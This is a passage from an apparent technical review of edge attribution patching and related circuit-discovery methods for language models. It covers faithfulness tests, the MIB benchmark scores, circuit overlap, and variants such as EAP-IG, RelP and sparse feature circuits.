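The Llama result is hard to interpret because the circuits may have been too small to be useful. The IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues list for the instruction-tuned Llama had only 3 to 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. In circuits this small, changing a single edge also lowers the Jaccard index a lot. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of just 0.75.

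The methods agree much more on which edges to leave out than on which to include. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, varying the data, the scoring method and other settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them. EAP and its variants therefore seem better at narrowing the search to a few hundred edges than at identifying which of those belong in the circuit.

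### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can share few edges and still work equally well. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence like A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. Using ACDC, they found 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

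The average overlap between circuits ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model. Circuits for equally common tokens overlapped only 0.013 to 0.032 more than circuits for tokens of different frequency. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges reappeared in all three runs on tokens of the same frequency. Even so, a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's data as on its own. In every model but the smallest, the edges common to at least three of the five token conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

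Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because small differences in the data can change which of several equivalent routes ACDC keeps. This explanation doesn't apply directly to EAP, which doesn't prune as it goes. EAP's circuits are more likely to vary because some edges score close to the cutoff. For both methods, though, low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that the model uses two different mechanisms.

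They repeated the analysis with EAP-IG and again found no consistent sign of circuits specialized for common or rare tokens. But when EAP-IG kept as many edges as ACDC, its circuits got 2% to 15% of answers right in the four larger models, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach half of the full model's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that methods which rank edges independently can select edges that don't connect into a working circuit. A high score can be accurate and the edge still useless in the circuit if the edges that feed it fall below the cutoff.

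## Faithfulness of whole circuits, and use in later research

A circuit that explains a behaviour should be able to produce it without the rest of the model. Researchers test this directly by corrupting every edge outside the circuit at once and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. High overlap with a known circuit and accurate scores for single edges don't guarantee that a circuit is faithful.

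### The faithfulness test

The test runs the model on the clean prompt. Each edge in the circuit carries its sender's output from the current run, while every other edge carries the sender's output from the corrupted run. The input to a node is therefore the sum, over all its incoming edges, of

i · z + (1 − i) · z′

where i is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other edge. Here z is the sender's output during the test itself, so it can differ from the normal clean output if the sender received some corrupted inputs. Damage can therefore build up along the circuit.

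Hanna and colleagues normalize the result so that they can compare tasks:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's metric, and b and b′ are the full model's metrics on clean and corrupted prompts. On their IOI data, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.3 would score (2.3 − 0.03)/(3.80 − 0.03), or about 0.60. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on clean prompts, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on corrupted prompts. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower the metric.

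Syed and colleagues didn't run this test in their 2023 paper, where they judged EAP's circuits by agreement with known ones. Hanna and colleagues ran it the following year.

### EAP on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built from EAP scores, EAP-IG scores and measured activation patching effects on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They wanted circuits with 1% to 2% of the model's edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Taking the top k edges often leaves nodes with no inputs or no outputs, so they built each circuit backwards from the model's output. At each step they added the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. They then deleted any node that still had no inputs.

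EAP's worst failure was on subject–verb agreement, where the model reads a phrase like "The keys on the cabinet" and has to prefer "are" to "is". Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, and at 100 and 200 edges the deletion step removed every edge. EAP had scored an edge essential for this task, the one from the embedding to the first MLP, too low. The other methods all scored that edge highly.

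On IOI, when the metric was logit difference, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while activation patching quickly passed 0.8. Better estimates of individual edges would therefore have helped, but EAP-IG didn't provide them. The gap did not appear when the metric was KL divergence.

On naming the country for a given capital, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every circuit size. On Greater-Than, its lead was about 0.1 for small circuits. On a task that asks for a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence had reached full faithfulness by 2,000 edges, while EAP was only halfway there and activation patching also fell short. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored so well because it missed attention heads that hurt performance.

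They repeated the comparison between EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Wherever the two methods differed noticeably, EAP-IG did better.

### How EAP-IG works

EAP measures the slope of the metric only at the clean run, so it misses an edge whose effect starts flat and grows later. EAP-IG borrows a remedy from integrated gradients, a 2017 method for finding which parts of an input matter to a network. It multiplies the same change in activation by an average of several gradients:

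EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (average gradient at m points between the corrupted and the clean input)

Suppose the metric changes by t² as t goes from 0 (clean) to 1 (corrupted). The true change is 1, but the slope, 2t, is zero at the clean end, so EAP gives a score of 0. Five-step EAP-IG averages the slopes at t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, so the score is 0.8. This is still too low because the five points include the clean end but not the corrupted end. With 50 steps, the score would be 0.98.

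In a real model, more steps don't necessarily bring the score closer to the activation patching effect. EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend, which changes all the activations together, whereas activation patching changes a single edge. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG didn't consistently have smaller errors than EAP. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the measured effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG did better among roughly the 50 most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

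Five steps take about five times as much compute as EAP, which is still far less than patching every edge. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. In the t² example, this gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1, the exact change. The method did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement.

### Overlap with a known circuit

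Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still not work. The smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the known IOI circuit had 0% faithfulness, and the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had 51%. Overlap scores give every node or edge equal weight, but losing one essential edge, such as the one from the embedding to the first MLP, can disable the whole circuit.

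Two circuits also have a single overlap score, even when their faithfulness on each other's tasks differs. The circuits for word categories and for capitals shared 58% of their combined nodes. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. EAP's success at recovering known circuits is therefore weak evidence that its circuits can do the task alone.

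### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that tests circuit-finding methods on larger models and harder tasks. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarizes the resulting curve in two ways. With f for faithfulness and k for the proportion of edges kept,

CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, with k running from 0 to 1

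The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 scores better than the full model on CPR, but on CMD it scores the same as a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.7.

These are some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report:

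| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs, Hanna and colleagues' version of EAP-IG, did best on average, though EAP and a few other methods were competitive. EAP-IG-inputs tied with EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small but did much better on the same task in Qwen-2.5. EAP did better on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions.

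EAP-IG is clearly better than EAP at finding circuits that perform well, but only slightly better at finding circuits that match the model. Averaged over the 11 combinations of model and task, its CMD is 0.07 and EAP's is 0.08. The gap in CPR is much larger. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list CPR scores for the same 11 combinations. EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP on all of them and averages 1.56, against 0.93 for EAP.

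Both measures give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 2% of the edges, the size Hanna and colleagues were aiming for, cover only 2% of the range of k. A method whose circuits did nothing below that size could still get a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, so EAP's CMD of 0.03 on IOI is compatible with the earlier finding that the faithfulness of its small IOI circuits stops rising at 0.6.

### Why exact patching did not always win

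Activation patching produced the best circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small, but it came far behind EAP on both Qwen-2.5 tasks, even though EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it fell behind partly because they ran this slow method on fewer examples.

A deeper problem is that activation patching scores each edge while the rest of the model is intact, but the faithfulness test removes thousands of edges together. If two edges are redundant, removing either one alone has no effect, so both score zero, but a circuit that leaves out both will fail. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that Guided-AP, their method for correcting attribution patching, can estimate isolated effects accurately without producing a faithful circuit. However, considering edges together doesn't guarantee better results either. Mueller and colleagues also tested a method that jointly learns which edges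 to keep, and it did worse than EAP on the Qwen-2.5 multiple-choice task (0.20 against 0.07, where lower is better).

EAP's results also depend on the values that replace the missing activations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used activations from the corrupted prompt and 0.29 when it used average activations. The benchmark's faithfulness test also uses corrupted prompts, so the corrupted-prompt version had the advantage of searching under the same conditions as the test.

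Scoring edges instead of whole components also made a large difference. Attribution patching on nodes had a CMD of 0.38 on the same task, probably because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges, including the useless ones.

### Circuit size depends on the target

Researchers also use faithfulness to compare models by counting the edges each one needs to reach a chosen level. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) used EAP-IG to compare two versions of GPT-2 small this way, one given ordinary further training and the other trained on inputs altered to mislead it. Both were over 99% accurate on IOI.

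| Faithfulness target | Edges needed, ordinary training | Edges needed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model with the smaller circuit at 70% has by far the larger circuit at 95%, about half of all its edges. The area under the faithfulness curve favors ordinary training, 0.87 to 0.60, so that average alone would hide the reversal. Elimadi tested only a coarse set of sizes, so the tie at 85% may not be exact.

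### A first stage for slower methods

Because EAP is fast, it is useful for narrowing a search that a slower method then finishes, as when Syed and colleagues combined it with ACDC. In 2025, a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop invited teams to improve on MIB's results. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) used EAP-IG to narrow the search before applying edge pruning. Edge pruning gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and trains these values to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible.

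Mondorf and colleagues set the starting masks from EAP-IG scores. They ranked the absolute scores within each layer, converted the ranks into probabilities of keeping each edge, and then trained the masks for 1,000 steps. Averaged over three combinations of model and task, CPR rose from 1.59 with EAP-IG alone to 1.75, while CMD got slightly worse, from 0.03 to 0.04. Almost all of the CPR gain came from IOI in GPT-2 small, and the other two results barely changed. They didn't report results for edge pruning without the EAP-IG start, so it's unclear how much the starting scores contributed.

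Averaging these refined scores with those from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG did better still, with a CPR of 1.83 and a CMD of 0.03. Another team kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how it selected edges. According to Arad and colleagues, it resampled the training data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. With this and two other changes to edge selection, CMD fell from 0.02 to 0.01 on IOI in Qwen-2.5 but rose from 0.14 to 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1.

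### Variants of the score

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) change the path along which EAP-IG takes its gradients. They examined an edge on IOI and found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of EAP-IG's straight path. They therefore choose each step by gradient descent, moving in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output on the corrupted input. This improved faithfulness by up to 17.7% on six tasks, although EAP-GP didn't lead at every circuit size. Flat stretches aren't errors in themselves, because the metric really doesn't change there, so the case for EAP-GP rests on how well its circuits perform.

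*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. It treats some nonlinear parts of the model as constants during the backward pass. For example, one common activation function multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1. RelP fixes σ(x) at its clean value, so the function is linear in x.

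For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on IOI, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. Jafari and colleagues tested components and learned features, not edges, which EAP scores. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended RelP to connections between single neurons. They report that it does better on MIB than any other attribution method.

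Changing the scoring method can greatly change the circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used EAP-IG and RelP to select important heads and MLPs in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Disabling a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. These circuits consisted largely of MLPs needed for every task, so they were important but not task-specific.

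### Sparse feature circuits

Heads and MLPs usually do several jobs at once, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. In 2024, Samuel Marks, Can Rager (who also co-wrote the EAP paper) and colleagues proposed building circuits from sparse features instead. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's activations, breaks each activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

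The sparse feature circuits method uses attribution patching's product of a change in activation and a gradient. It combines this product with integrated gradients, but it blends activations, whereas Hanna and colleagues blend input embeddings. The blending must be done separately for each layer, so computing time grows with the model's depth. The graph also differs from EAP's because each feature connects only to features in the next layer. MIB includes a version that blends activations in the same way for ordinary edges, called EAP-IG-activations.

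Arora and colleagues question whether the extra features are necessary. Using RelP on Llama-3.1 8B, they found that about 200 ordinary MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement.

### New settings

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) adapts EAP and EAP-IG to graph neural networks, which process data such as road maps by passing messages between connected points. The same neuron acts at every point, so the method averages each edge's score over all the points. It then builds the circuit from complete paths between input and output, which rules out the disconnected pieces that EAP's top-k selection can leave.

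A later study tested EAP and EAP-IG on a network trained to find shortest paths, for which theory predicts an optimal circuit of 10 parameters. Both methods found this circuit in a graph of 18,240 edges. But ranking the connections by their weights also found it, so the test was too easy to show any advantage for EAP.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* uses EAP-IG to decide where to edit a model's knowledge. After an ordinary edit, a model may name a country's new leader correctly but still give the old leader's party. The paper's method finds the circuit for a chain of such facts and fine-tunes only its components. In GPT-2 Large, this gave 50.4% accuracy on questions that need several steps, compared with 24.1% for the same kind of fine-tuning on the full model and 35.0% for the best earlier method. The earlier method was better at recalling the edited fact itself, at 71.7% against 64.9%.

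Most of these 2026 studies use EAP-IG, including those by Elimadi and by Li and Subramani, and the work on knowledge editing. He et al. use both plain EAP and EAP-IG. Elimadi also uses plain attribution patching, but to score sparse features rather than edges.

### A rival without corrupted prompts

Every version of EAP that compares two prompts depends on a well-chosen corrupted prompt. Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which *Beyond Patching* introduced in November 2026, replaces the corrupted prompt with paraphrases of the clean one. It takes the gradient of the task metric with respect to the model's weights and averages it over five paraphrases of each of 100 examples. Within each layer, it then finds the few directions these gradients share. Heads and MLP weight matrices score highly if they contribute a lot to those directions and if the layer's gradients are consistent across examples.

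On six tasks in GPT-2 small, SCA ranked heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, and on four of them it did better among the top ten heads. On IOI, the ten highest-ranked heads from both SCA and EAP-IG all belong to the known circuit. SCA still requires some task design, because its metric requires a right and a wrong answer and the evaluation used corrupted prompts. It also ranks only components, so it can't replace EAP for finding which connections between them matter.
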